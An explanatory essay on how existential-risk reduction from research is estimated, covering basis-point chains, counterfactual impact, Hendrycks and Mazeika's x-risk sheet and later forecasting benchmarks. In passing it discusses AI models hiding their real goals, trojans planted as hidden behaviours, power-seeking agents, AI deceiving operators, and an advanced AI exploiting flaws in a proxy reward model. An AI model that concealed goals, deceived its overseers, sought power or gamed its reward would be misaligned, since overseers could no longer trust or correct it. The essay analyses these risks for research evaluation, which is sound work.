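# Templates and numerical estimates of how much a research project reduces existential risk

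## What the tools try to measure

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the candidates researchers discuss most. A small field works on these risks, and philanthropists fund much of the work because they expect it to make a catastrophe less likely. People in the field have devised several ways to support that claim: questionnaires that authors fill in about their own projects, scoring schemes that rank problems, and calculations of the cost of reducing risk by a given amount.

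Two estimates of "risk reduced" may refer to different events, because writers define existential risk in slightly different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the term to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Linch Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off ...?*, asked how much money a 0.01% cut in existential risk is worth, and counted a catastrophe as existential if it permanently leaves the future worth less than half of what it could have been. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation.) NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of estimation methods for the charity evaluator SoGive, considers only extinction for simplicity, which leaves out cases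 such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

### A success that nobody can observe

The effect of a project to reduce existential risk can't be counted the way a vaccine trial counts who gets sick, because the project's intended result is that a catastrophe does not happen. If a century passes without a catastrophe, the project may have prevented one, another project may have done so, or there may never have been any danger. Bostrom's example of the last case is the first atomic test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because he uses "risk" to mean the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. In this sense, a project can reduce the risk of a catastrophe that later turns out to have been physically impossible.

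With most hazards, societies wait for accidents and then improve their precautions, but Bostrom points out that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors".

All this removes the ordinary penalty for exaggeration. A researcher can write in a closing paragraph that a new method "may contribute to safer AI", and no later event will prove the claim wrong. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained that the hope of reducing existential risk motivates much AI safety research, while the literature relies on "inchoate hazard analysis", a half-formed notion of what might go wrong and how the work would help. They proposed that authors fill in a form called an x-risk sheet. Other tools require a numerical estimate. All of them are meant to make the claim specific enough for somebody else to dispute.

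### Basis points, counterfactuals and margins

The usual unit for a small reduction in existential risk is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. A project that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% reduces the risk by one basis point.

An estimate of risk reduction can be ambiguous about both the size of the cut and the period it covers. "Cuts the risk by 1%" could mean a fall from 10% to 9%, which is 100 basis points, or from 10% to 9.9%, which is 10. In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism*, SoGive went through the replies to Zhang's question and found that most people seemed to mean one basis point off the total risk this century, though they had not made this clear. NunoSempere had also given a separate range for one basis point off the risk in every year of the century. Those yearly cuts add up to nearly 100 basis points, so a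 reader who confuses the two measures can be wrong by a factor of nearly 100.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an accident victim, but damages the victim's spine. The bystander appears to have saved a life, but the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury. The typical case in research is milder. If another laboratory would have published the same method six months later, the project has made the method available six months earlier. 80,000 Hours notes that such replacement is more likely in crowded fields.

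One reply to Zhang applied the same subtraction to the whole x-risk research community, then about 100 people: the risk in a world without them minus the risk in the actual world. Dividing the result by 100 would give the average researcher's contribution. Funders usually want to know the marginal effect, which is the effect of one more project, researcher or dollar given what people are already doing. The average and marginal effects can differ a great deal, since early researchers may have taken the easiest problems. Zhang's own figures were for marginal spending and did not cover what the community had achieved so far.

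Counterfactual impacts also do not always sum to the total benefit. Suppose that a project needs both a funder and a particular scientist. The whole result depends on each of them, so their counterfactual impacts sum to twice the benefit. NunoSempere mentions a remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the credit so that the parts sum to the whole. Nobody can calculate it exactly for existential risk. As a crude approximation, NunoSempere suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needs.

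### The basic chain

Estimating a project's effect requires a theory of impact, which is a stated chain of steps from the project's output to its intended result. Stanford's *Unlocking Research Potential*, a guide for academics, recommends starting with the intended result and asking what would have to happen, or be true, for it to occur.

Take an invented project. A small team asks for $1 million to develop a test that detects whether an AI model is hiding its real goals. For the test to prevent a catastrophe, a catastrophe has to be a real possibility, and hidden goals have to be one of the ways in which it could come about. The team has to get the test to work. The companies that build the most capable models then have to use it, and they must not have been about to get an equally good test from someone else. Giving each condition a number and multiplying yields the simplest quantitative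 model of a safety project:

risk reduced = baseline risk × share of that risk the project addresses × chance the research succeeds × chance it is adopted × counterfactual share

All the values below are invented, like the project itself.

| Factor | Question for the estimator | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | How likely is a catastrophe this century without the project? | 10% | 10% |
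| Share addressed | How much of that risk would disappear if the test worked and developers used it? | 20% | 2% |
| Success | How likely is the team to produce a working test? | 5% | 0.1% |
| Adoption | If the test works, how likely are developers to use it? | 30% | 0.03% |
| Counterfactual share | How much of the benefit would the world have missed without this team? | 30% | 0.009% |

The result is 0.009%, or 0.9 basis points, at a cost of about $1.1 million per basis point. This means the project has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

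Each factor is estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. The 30% for adoption is the chance that developers will use the test if it works, which may be far higher than the chance that they will use whatever the team produces. An estimator who also lowers the adoption figure because the research might fail counts that risk twice.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with the baseline risk, for which published figures vary widely. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited some estimates for AI in the single digits over the next century, while NunoSempere used 7% to 30% for all extinction risks together over roughly the same period. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how AI companies might divide their computing power, starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. With 75% in place of 10%, the invented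 project removes 6.75 basis points and the price falls to about $150,000 per basis point, although the research is the same. But the paper cites 75% as an estimate for a period of rapid AI progress with almost no safety effort. A marginal calculation needs the risk that remains after everyone else's efforts, so using a no-effort figure credits the new project with reductions that other people will make.

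The arithmetic helps people find where they disagree, which is hard to do with a claim as vague as "This work is relevant to safety". A critic who thinks that developers would adopt the test 3% of the time, but accepts the other four values, gets $11 million per basis point. The critic and the team then know that they disagree about how AI companies behave, on which there is at least some evidence.

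Hendrycks and Mazeika urge caution about any such chain because, they argue, modern safety engineering has moved away from tracing accidents back along a single line of causes. Complex systems fail through feedback loops and diffuse conditions such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture. Requiring every project to show a direct link to a disaster excludes work on those conditions. A dataset that draws two hundred other researchers into a neglected problem may matter more than a finished test, but it has no obvious place in the five factors. An estimator can include such effects in the share addressed, but then the estimate depends mostly on that one guess and the chain no longer explains much.

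The formula also cannot produce a negative number, even though projects can do harm. NunoSempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community has made matters worse by advertising to less scrupulous people how powerful AI might become. A complete estimate therefore subtracts a second chain for the harm, which can easily change the result. If the invented project had a 1% chance of hastening dangerous systems enough to raise the risk by one percentage point, the expected harm would be one basis point, slightly more than the expected benefit.

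Both difficulties arise because the inputs are judgements. Multiplying the five guesses also multiplies their errors. NunoSempere warns that someone who pushes this kind of estimate far enough may fail to convince others and may come to distrust the result themselves.

### Four kinds of output

The tools differ mainly in how much of this chain they cover and in the form of the answer. Their results for the same invented project could take four forms.

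A questionnaire produces a written argument. The team would explain which failure the test guards against, how the test would reach developers, and what might go wrong. A reader can spot missing steps and compare the reasoning with another project's, but cannot tell which of two well-argued projects does more good, or whether either does enough to justify its cost.

A rank or score is more compact. The best-known scheme rates problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Hidden goals in AI models, for example, might score high on importance and moderately on the other two. Such scores would let a funder sort a long list quickly, but treating them as quantities can mislead. NunoSempere objects that an intervention with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable, and that a rubric may even get the order wrong if it gives too little weight to the most important qualities.

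An absolute figure, such as 0.9 basis points, allows the widest comparisons. Zhang's discussion supposes that asteroids pose a one-in-a-million risk this century and that a $100,000 project would avert a tenth of it. The project would then remove a thousandth of a basis point, at $100 million per basis point. A funder can compare that with the AI project's $1.1 million per basis point, even though the projects are otherwise unrelated, and can judge either against a fixed limit on what to pay. The comparison holds only if both estimators used the same definition of catastrophe and the same period, and took similar care over their guesses.

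The fourth kind of output is an intermediate or relative quantity rather than an amount of risk. An intermediate quantity might be a quality-adjusted research year (a year of research weighted by factors like the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work), and a relative one might be "three times as valuable as that other grant". Evaluators can compare two fellowships' costs per research year without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Similarly, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, scaling the 75% baseline changes only the model's risk levels, provided that a pause in development still cuts the hazard by the same proportion. These outputs have a narrower range of uses. Choosing between a fellowship and a lobbying campaign on the basis of research years requires a way to convert between the two, and NunoSempere observes that this again requires a relative-value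 judgement or a direct estimate of risk. Knowing how many times more valuable one grant is than another also doesn't establish whether either was worth making.

### Why no trial can settle the matter

In medicine and global health, evaluators would answer most of these questions with a randomized trial. They would give the treatment to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and compare the results. This is impossible for existential risk because there is only one world and no control group. Even if an experimenter could run copies of the world, a trial that met the usual statistical standards would need roughly 170 million worlds with the invented project and as many without it to detect the project's effect, a fall in risk from 10% to 9.991%.

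Trials could conceivably be run on proxies, the earlier and more frequent events on the way to the result. NunoSempere considers testing whether lobbying gets laws passed, but rejects the idea because most interventions of this kind offer too few cases. Fellowships look more promising because they admit new groups of people every year. An organiser could choose at random among strong applicants, or at least compare those who only just got in with those who only just missed.

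Without a comparison group, a harmful programme can look beneficial. 80,000 Hours describes Scared Straight, an American programme that appeared to make children less likely to commit crimes because crime rates fell among the participants. The rates fell faster among children who had not taken part, so the programme's net effect was to increase crime.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find effective work on behalf of animals, tested two of its services in randomised trials that measured proxies. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes the trials, both of which the charity registered in advance. It randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a one-hour advice call, and 161 of 321 to invite to a nine-week online course. It told the rest that it could not offer them the service. Six months after they applied, it asked both groups about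 four indicators, including their career plans and attitudes. The charity read the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, though not with attitudes. But many people did not answer the follow-up survey, more of them in the control group, which may have skewed the comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The charity also conceded that it could not easily work out from its indicators what it wanted to know, which was how much the services benefited animals relative to their cost.

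There is less evidence than this about AI safety fellowships. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine programmes and found, as a preliminary result, that around 80% were still working in AI safety. That result would be much more impressive if 20% of comparable applicants had entered the field without a fellowship than if 75% had. Clay asked for help finding the real figure, but according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody appears to have taken up the question. A funder could learn from a good trial how many people a fellowship adds to the field, but would still have to guess how likely their research is to succeed, whether anyone would use it, and how large the danger was to begin with.

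## The x-risk sheet for machine learning papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet, a form for machine learning papers that researchers can fill in without estimating any probabilities. Seven of its fifteen questions need a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

Questions 1 to 8 are about how the work might make advanced AI safer in the long run. Questions 9 to 14 are about whether it would also make AI more powerful, and question 15 is for anything else. As examples, Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, including two they had written with colleagues.

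### The fifteen questions

In question 1, the author explains how the work could reduce existential risk, and ideally answers likely objections or states what would change their mind. Questions 2 and 3 cover the work's direct and diffuse effects. A direct effect addresses a particular way AI could go wrong, such as deceiving its operators or seeking power. A diffuse effect changes the surrounding conditions, such as audits, documentation or competition between companies. In question 4, the author describes a future in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Hendrycks and Mazeika included this question to identify research that is useful but could never prevent such a disaster. An author without a suitable scenario may describe some other large benefit instead.

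In question 9, the author argues that the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, meaning a model's ability across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, prediction and planning. In question 10, the author argues the other side, naming a way the work could speed up progress in capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Question 15 is for any remaining comments. In the sample sheets, authors mostly use it to explain why they did or didn't tick a box.

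The boxes are for warning signs, so a tick counts against the work, though never decisively.

| Box | The author ticks it if... |
|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on the training settings |
| 6. Problem difficulty | no practical system could plausibly ever do the task much better than humans |
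| 7. Human unreliability | the approach depends strongly on hand-crafted features, expert supervision or human reliability |
| 8. Competitive pressures | the approach trades off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness |
| 11. General tasks | the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study |
| 12. General goals | the work improves, or helps others improve, any of a long list of abilities that includes efficiency, reasoning and planning |
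| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | the work makes AI safer along with, or by means of, advances in capabilities |

Boxes 5 to 8 are about whether the research will matter by the time advanced AI exists. Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI, and Hendrycks and Mazeika expect little from untested proposals because plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning. Box 6 concerns counterfactual impact, since if humans are already close to the best that any system could do at a task, human-level AI will have the skill anyway and may make earlier work on it obsolete. Hendrycks and Mazeika left this box empty for a paper on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. Unaided humans can't find trojans by inspecting a network,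 so human-level AI would not automatically be able to find them.

They give two reasons for box 7. One is the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. The other is Gilb's law, the maxim that "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." The reason for box 8 is that a company that adopts a safety method that greatly reduces performance falls behind competitors that don't use it. A tick is therefore evidence that the method is not viable unless regulators require it.

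Boxes 11 to 14 are for signs that the work also advances capabilities. Box 13 covers work on skills that are closely tied to general ability in humans, the available example of general intelligence, because improving such a skill in AI may amount to making AI more intelligent. Box 14 covers research that pursues safety through more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this route unnecessary, since rapid progress in machine learning has already given safety researchers plenty to work on.

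### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The form takes much of its vocabulary from industrial risk analysis, which Hendrycks and Mazeika summarise in an equation:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, including how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much contact people or property have with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The managers of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard, by building far from towns, which reduces exposure, or by giving workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability.

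Nobody is supposed to put numbers into the equation, although it looks like the five-factor chain for the invented project. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign merely indicates that the terms interact. They use the equation to sort research. Alignment research makes the AI itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability. A fourth category, systemic safety, includes work such as cyberdefence and affects all three terms. Their sample answers to question 2 use the same vocabulary. A method for detecting anomalies reduces exposure to hazards, and a method for making game-playing agents behave morally reduces the hazards themselves.

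A longer version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope. If people lose control of an advanced AI, their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is "limitlessly great". This conveys why permanent disasters differ in kind from other disasters, but the equation would be useless for comparing projects, because every existential risk would be infinite even after a project had halved its probability.

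Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper does include one measure that can be calculated, called nines of reliability. A system that works with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Under the simplifying assumption that existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each added nine makes catastrophe ten times less likely and civilisation last ten times longer on average. They infer that the returns from adding nines do not diminish steeply.

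Basis points and expected lifetime can rank the same improvements in opposite orders. Suppose the risk is 10% per century, so civilisation's expected lifetime is roughly 10 centuries. Cutting the risk to 1% removes 900 basis points from this century's risk and adds about 90 centuries. A further cut to 0.1% removes 90 basis points but adds about 900 centuries. The second cut is worth more only if it lasts through those later centuries, which would be a strong claim for a machine learning paper. The form has no question about nines or about how long an effect would last.

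### Why the form accepts indirect effects

Question 3 reflects Hendrycks and Mazeika's objection to demanding a direct link from every project to a disaster. They follow safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson, who treat safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines. Leveson considers safety culture the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of factors also includes the cost of adding safety features, the resources of safety teams, and whether researchers are rewarded for safety work that does not advance capabilities.

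The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for example, attributes the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to failures of management and governance. Boeing gave in to financial pressure to compete with an Airbus plane, made faulty assumptions about critical technology and pilots, and had a culture of concealment. It also had too much influence over its regulators. An engineer who traced the crashes to a faulty component would miss most of these causes and would probably recommend a better component.

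Hendrycks and Mazeika describe indirect ways to reduce AI risk besides drawing researchers to a neglected problem. Early work can prevent expensive repairs. For example, the designers of many early internet protocols did not build in security, and the internet is still less secure than it might have been. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. If a crisis forces governments to act quickly, officials will also need methods that people have already tested.

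These arguments make diffuse effects plausible, but the evidence comes from industries where investigators could examine accidents and compare organisations, so applying the lessons to existential risk relies on analogy. Some risk analysts have found the analogy useful. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on modelling how people might lose control of AI, recommends Leveson's approach, and its author recalls using it as a starting point for risk modelling at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. This suggests practical interest in the approach but doesn't establish how much any particular paper improves safety.

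### Weighing safety against capabilities

The second half of the form addresses the worry that safety researchers may accidentally make AI more capable, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. They consider the overall effect of capabilities on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal or if somebody misuses it.

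Truthfulness, one of their examples, is only partly a safety goal. They divide it into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Improving a model's accuracy makes it more capable, so they recommend working on the other two. They have similar doubts about training language models on users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a method that supposedly teaches "human values" may mainly teach the model to do its tasks better.

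Ordinary progress can also raise safety scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against their ability to detect anomalies (inputs unlike those they normally handle). The more accurate models tended to detect anomalies better. A team could therefore report progress in anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier, which the rest of the field was about to do anyway.

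They recommend that researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, and then measure its effect on something that tracks general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. The safety gain should exceed what more capable models would have brought by default. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a safety–capabilities ratio, but they add "so to speak". That qualification is important because the two measurements share no unit. Suppose one method adds five points to an anomaly-detection score and one point to accuracy, while another adds two points to anomaly detection and none to accuracy. The second method has the better ratio, but we can't tell from these numbers which one leaves the world safer.

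Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities, such as reasoning, before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of other problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to make those advances. Another objection is that a well-intentioned laboratory needs to stay ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any laboratory could reliably keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

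The advice to wait for others assumes that the rest of the field will make an advance anyway. The same assumption can excuse externalities, because a safety team that makes the advance slightly sooner then does little harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika used this defence in their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. They admitted under question 10 that they had modified a popular software library to run a language model more efficiently, and that this contributed to capabilities research. Box 12 lists efficiency, but they left it empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. The defence is reasonable in this case, but researchers in a crowded field could use it to excuse almost any advance.

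The form doesn't require the two measurements the paper recommends. Authors can complete questions 9 to 14 with an argument and some ticked boxes, and none of the five sample sheets gives a measured change in safety or capabilities.

### The sample sheet for adversarial training

The most self-critical of the five samples concerns *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An image classifier can make an egregious mistake when someone alters a picture slightly in the right way. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the alterations that most increase a network's error, and the network learns from the altered pictures. Each altered picture must stay within a set ℓp distance of the original. The ℓp distances are a family of formulas for combining the changes to individual pixels.

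The argument linking altered pictures to human extinction has several steps. In the future, people may direct an advanced AI by having it maximise a score from a second model, which serves as a proxy for human values and will have flaws. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare the advanced AI to an attacker with full knowledge of a network, because its search for higher scores will lead it to behaviour that exploits those flaws. If the AI also has great power over human lives, the result could be catastrophic. Training the proxy to withstand attacks would make it harder to exploit.

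The argument's weak point is the distance metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede in their answer to question 1 that ℓp distances may turn out to be irrelevant to proxies. Limiting pixel changes makes sense for a picture, but an advanced AI could look for high scores in unforeseen ways that don't resemble a slight change to anything. The two reply that the general method could eventually work for proxies "given a suitable distance metric". This leaves a difficult part of the problem to future researchers, and a sceptic could reasonably discount the whole argument for that reason.

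They ticked boxes 6 and 8. They gave no reason for box 6. A possible reason is that people usually recognise a picture despite tiny changes to its pixels, so human-level vision might come with this kind of robustness. For box 8, they explained that adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, makes training considerably more expensive and is harder to implement, and that most real-world image classifiers did not use it. They hoped that further research would reduce these drawbacks.

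The same loss of accuracy counts in the paper's favour under question 9. Because the method makes a network more robust and less capable, Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that it directly improves the balance between safety and capabilities. The two answers are consistent, but it is awkward that a method can do well on question 9 because of the same drawback that would stop companies from adopting it.

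Under question 10, they mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve pretrained language models. They left boxes 11 and 12 empty because that improvement was a one-off with limited potential and was not part of the paper under review. A stricter assessor might have ticked box 12, which also covers work that helps others improve general capabilities.

### An answer without a score

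The form doesn't combine its answers into a total. According to its instructions, individual responses "do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance" to reducing existential risk. Adversarial training has two ticks and Jiminy Cricket has one, but that doesn't make adversarial training twice as doubtful. Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika rate research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but the form doesn't ask for those ratings.

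The form covers the five factors of the basic chain unevenly. It does not require a baseline risk. Questions 1, 2 and 4 cover how the work would address part of that risk, but not how large a part. Question 5 concerns whether the result will hold up, and questions 7 and 8 concern whether anyone could rely on the method and would adopt it. Question 6 covers one kind of counterfactual, replacement by a future AI, but no question covers replacement by another research team.

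The ticks are less informative than they seem. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked six of the 40 boxes in the five samples, and never ticked boxes 5, 11, 12 or 14. They chose the papers as examples of work that reduces risk, so the samples don't include a completed sheet for a paper that fails to reduce risk.

An empty box is also ambiguous, because authors are supposed to leave a box empty if the question doesn't apply. One sample sheet covers a proof that optimal decision-makers tend to seek power in certain simplified settings. Box 5 is empty, although the proof is not a demonstration on leading-edge models. Hendrycks and Mazeika may have thought that the assumptions were weak enough, or that the demand for a demonstration didn't apply to theory, but readers can't tell which from the sheet.

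Self-assessment makes such judgements harder to trust. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* proposes developing guidelines for safety researchers. Its author worries that current attitudes might come from motivated reasoning by people who want to keep doing their research and would probably continue even if they saw a compelling case against it. Question 10 offers some protection by making authors argue against themselves, but they decide how hard to try. For the paper on power-seeking, the answer is "N/A". Researchers have since attached sheets to other papers, and critics have raised concerns about box-ticking.

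### What diffuse effects add, and what nobody can check

Because the form accepts diffuse effects, estimators can credit work that the basic chain handles badly, such as the proof about power-seeking. The proof contains no safety technique that a company could adopt, so an estimator who used only the chain might enter zero for adoption and get zero for the whole project. In their answer to question 3, Hendrycks and Mazeika credit the proof with strengthening safety culture and building agreement that power-seeking matters. If more researchers then work on the problem, the proof may have done more good than a mediocre technique that one company tried and abandoned.

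Almost any safety paper could make the same claim. "Safety culture" appears among the diffuse effects in four of the five samples, but none of them contains an estimate of how much the culture would improve. Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. The adversarial training sheet lists "safety feature costs" among the factors the work affects without specifying whether they rise or fall, and it describes the method as having been too expensive for most users.

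The direct claims in the samples are easier to dispute than the claims about safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that the work on trojans could prove irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced AI looks very different from the trojans that researchers plant today, and later researchers could find evidence about that. They give no comparable condition for the claims about safety culture. A paper may have helped whether the culture improves or deteriorates, since the culture might have been worse without it.

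The same freedom applies to diffuse harms. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that better anomaly detection could help totalitarian regimes entrench themselves, and that reliable trojan detection could make armies more willing to trust AI weapons. In both cases they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm, without estimating either. They may be right, but critics have no figure to challenge. In the basic chain, a critic of the invented project could at least replace 30% with 3%.

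Authors could make part of a diffuse claim testable by predicting an intermediate result. For example, they could predict that at least ten other teams will use their benchmark within three years, and state the number below which they would withdraw the claim. Adversarial training would have passed a similar test because it became a common baseline for later robustness research, but it would have failed a test of whether companies adopted it, at least by the time Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet. Neither result would measure how much the research reduced existential risk, but a funder could use both to judge the next proposal that promises to improve safety culture.

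## Two published sheets checked against later evidence

Besides their five samples, Hendrycks and Mazeika have attached sheets to new papers they wrote with colleagues. Two of these sheets make claims that outsiders can compare with other evidence. One accompanies a 2022 paper on training AI models to forecast world events, and the other a 2023 paper on reading and changing the internal states of language models. Andy Zou is the lead author of both papers.

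### From better forecasts to fewer wars

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. The questions include when the US-Canada border will reopen and how many seats will fall vacant on the US Supreme Court in 2021. The researchers tested models on events that had already happened, but gave them only news articles from before each question closed. The best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the crowd of human forecasters and 50% for guessing.

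In the sheet, Zou and colleagues argue that automated forecasts could settle factual questions that influence policy. Political leaders would then make better decisions and avoid crises that might start a large war. Since war would speed up the use of AI in weapons, fewer wars would mean less danger from AI. For the paper to prevent a catastrophe in this way, it has to make forecasts more accurate, leaders have to trust the forecasts enough to act on them, and their actions have to prevent a war.

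Accuracy is the easiest part to check. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 17 language models about events that had not happened yet, so the answers could not have been in their training data. They graded each forecast by its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On a set of 200 questions, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) scored 0.096 as a group, members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. These figures are for 2024 models, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

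Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had human help, because it could see the crowd's current forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. The best model without that information scored 0.136. Zou and colleagues had left box 7, on human reliability, empty, partly because they wanted to build systems that would eventually do without human forecasters. Two years later, the leading systems still did better when they were given human forecasts.

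Zou and colleagues raise several doubts under question 15. Forecasting tournaments refine the probabilities of events people already have in mind, but leaders may gain far more from learning about a danger nobody had thought to ask about. Leaders might also delay a decision until the forecast is more certain, or hear "3%" and assume the event won't happen. Zou and colleagues also quote a warning by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody knows how to design a tournament to test judgements of probabilities below 1%. This limitation matters for a project about existential risk because one basis point is a hundredth of 1%.

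*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) partly addresses the shortage of rare events by having models forecast the later turns of Freeciv, a computer strategy game that researchers can run as often as they like. One task was to name an amount of money that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In an analysis of the longest forecasts, the treasury fell below that amount about half the time. A game is a poor substitute for international politics, but this is the kind of error Zou and colleagues feared, because a leader who relied on such forecasts would underestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

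Neither benchmark tests whether leaders use AI forecasts or avoid wars as a result. Anyone applying the basic chain to the Autocast paper would still have to guess those factors, and could reasonably choose very small numbers.

### Whether forecasting research makes AI more capable

Zou and colleagues were candid about capabilities. They ticked box 12 because their work helps other researchers improve prediction, which in turn improves planning. Under question 10, they quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence." In a comment on question 14, they said that the research advances the study of narrow AI systems and that its relationship to general capabilities was unclear.

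They left box 13 empty because IQ predicts forecasting skill in humans, but not overwhelmingly, and the correlation is especially weak at the extremes. People can also partly learn to forecast. The weak correlation at the extremes is limited support for their choice, because IQ varies little among people with very high IQs, so the correlation would shrink there even if IQ mattered a great deal in the whole population. Leaving the box empty was still defensible, but that depends more on whether a moderate correlation counts as "highly predicted", the form's wording.

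Zou and colleagues hoped that researchers could engineer better forecasting systems without improving the general abilities of the models inside them. They "would suggest that safety researchers stop working on this problem" if capabilities externalities still proved hard to avoid. This is the most useful sentence in the sheet because critics can see from it what kind of evidence would count against the project. But Zou and colleagues don't specify how large the externalities would have to be or how to measure them.

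Later data show that more capable models forecast better. Karger and colleagues compared Brier scores with scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots based on users' preferences, and found a correlation of −0.68. The sign is negative because lower Brier scores are better. The correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used in training was −0.67. Lee and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.68 between forecasting accuracy on ForecastBench and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, for 23 models. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

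These data are relevant to the worry behind box 13, but the box is about which skills go together in humans, and the data are about machines. They therefore don't show that Zou and colleagues should have ticked the box, or that safety researchers should now stop.

The correlation also doesn't show that forecasting research raises capabilities. Larger models with more training tend to be better at many tasks, so forecasts could improve even if nobody worked on forecasting. Lee and colleagues included some questions that required no forecasting, because a model could answer them by finding a figure in the report on the game so far. Accuracy on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the Epoch index.

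Applying the stopping condition would require an experiment. Researchers could train a model to forecast, give a copy the same amount of ordinary training, and compare how much each improved on unrelated tasks. A larger improvement in the forecasting model would be evidence of an externality. Comparing finished models from different companies can't provide that evidence.

The Autocast results offer some support for the hope that engineering can improve forecasts. Zou and colleagues combined accuracy on different kinds of questions into one score with a maximum of 100. The language model T5 scored 32.4 with 0.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 32.5 with 2.8 billion, so size alone made almost no difference. When they gave the larger version a system for finding relevant news articles, the score rose to 40.6. The core of that system came from earlier work on question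 answering, so using it did little to advance capabilities. However, Karger and colleagues found that access to recent news did not improve the 2024 models' forecasts.

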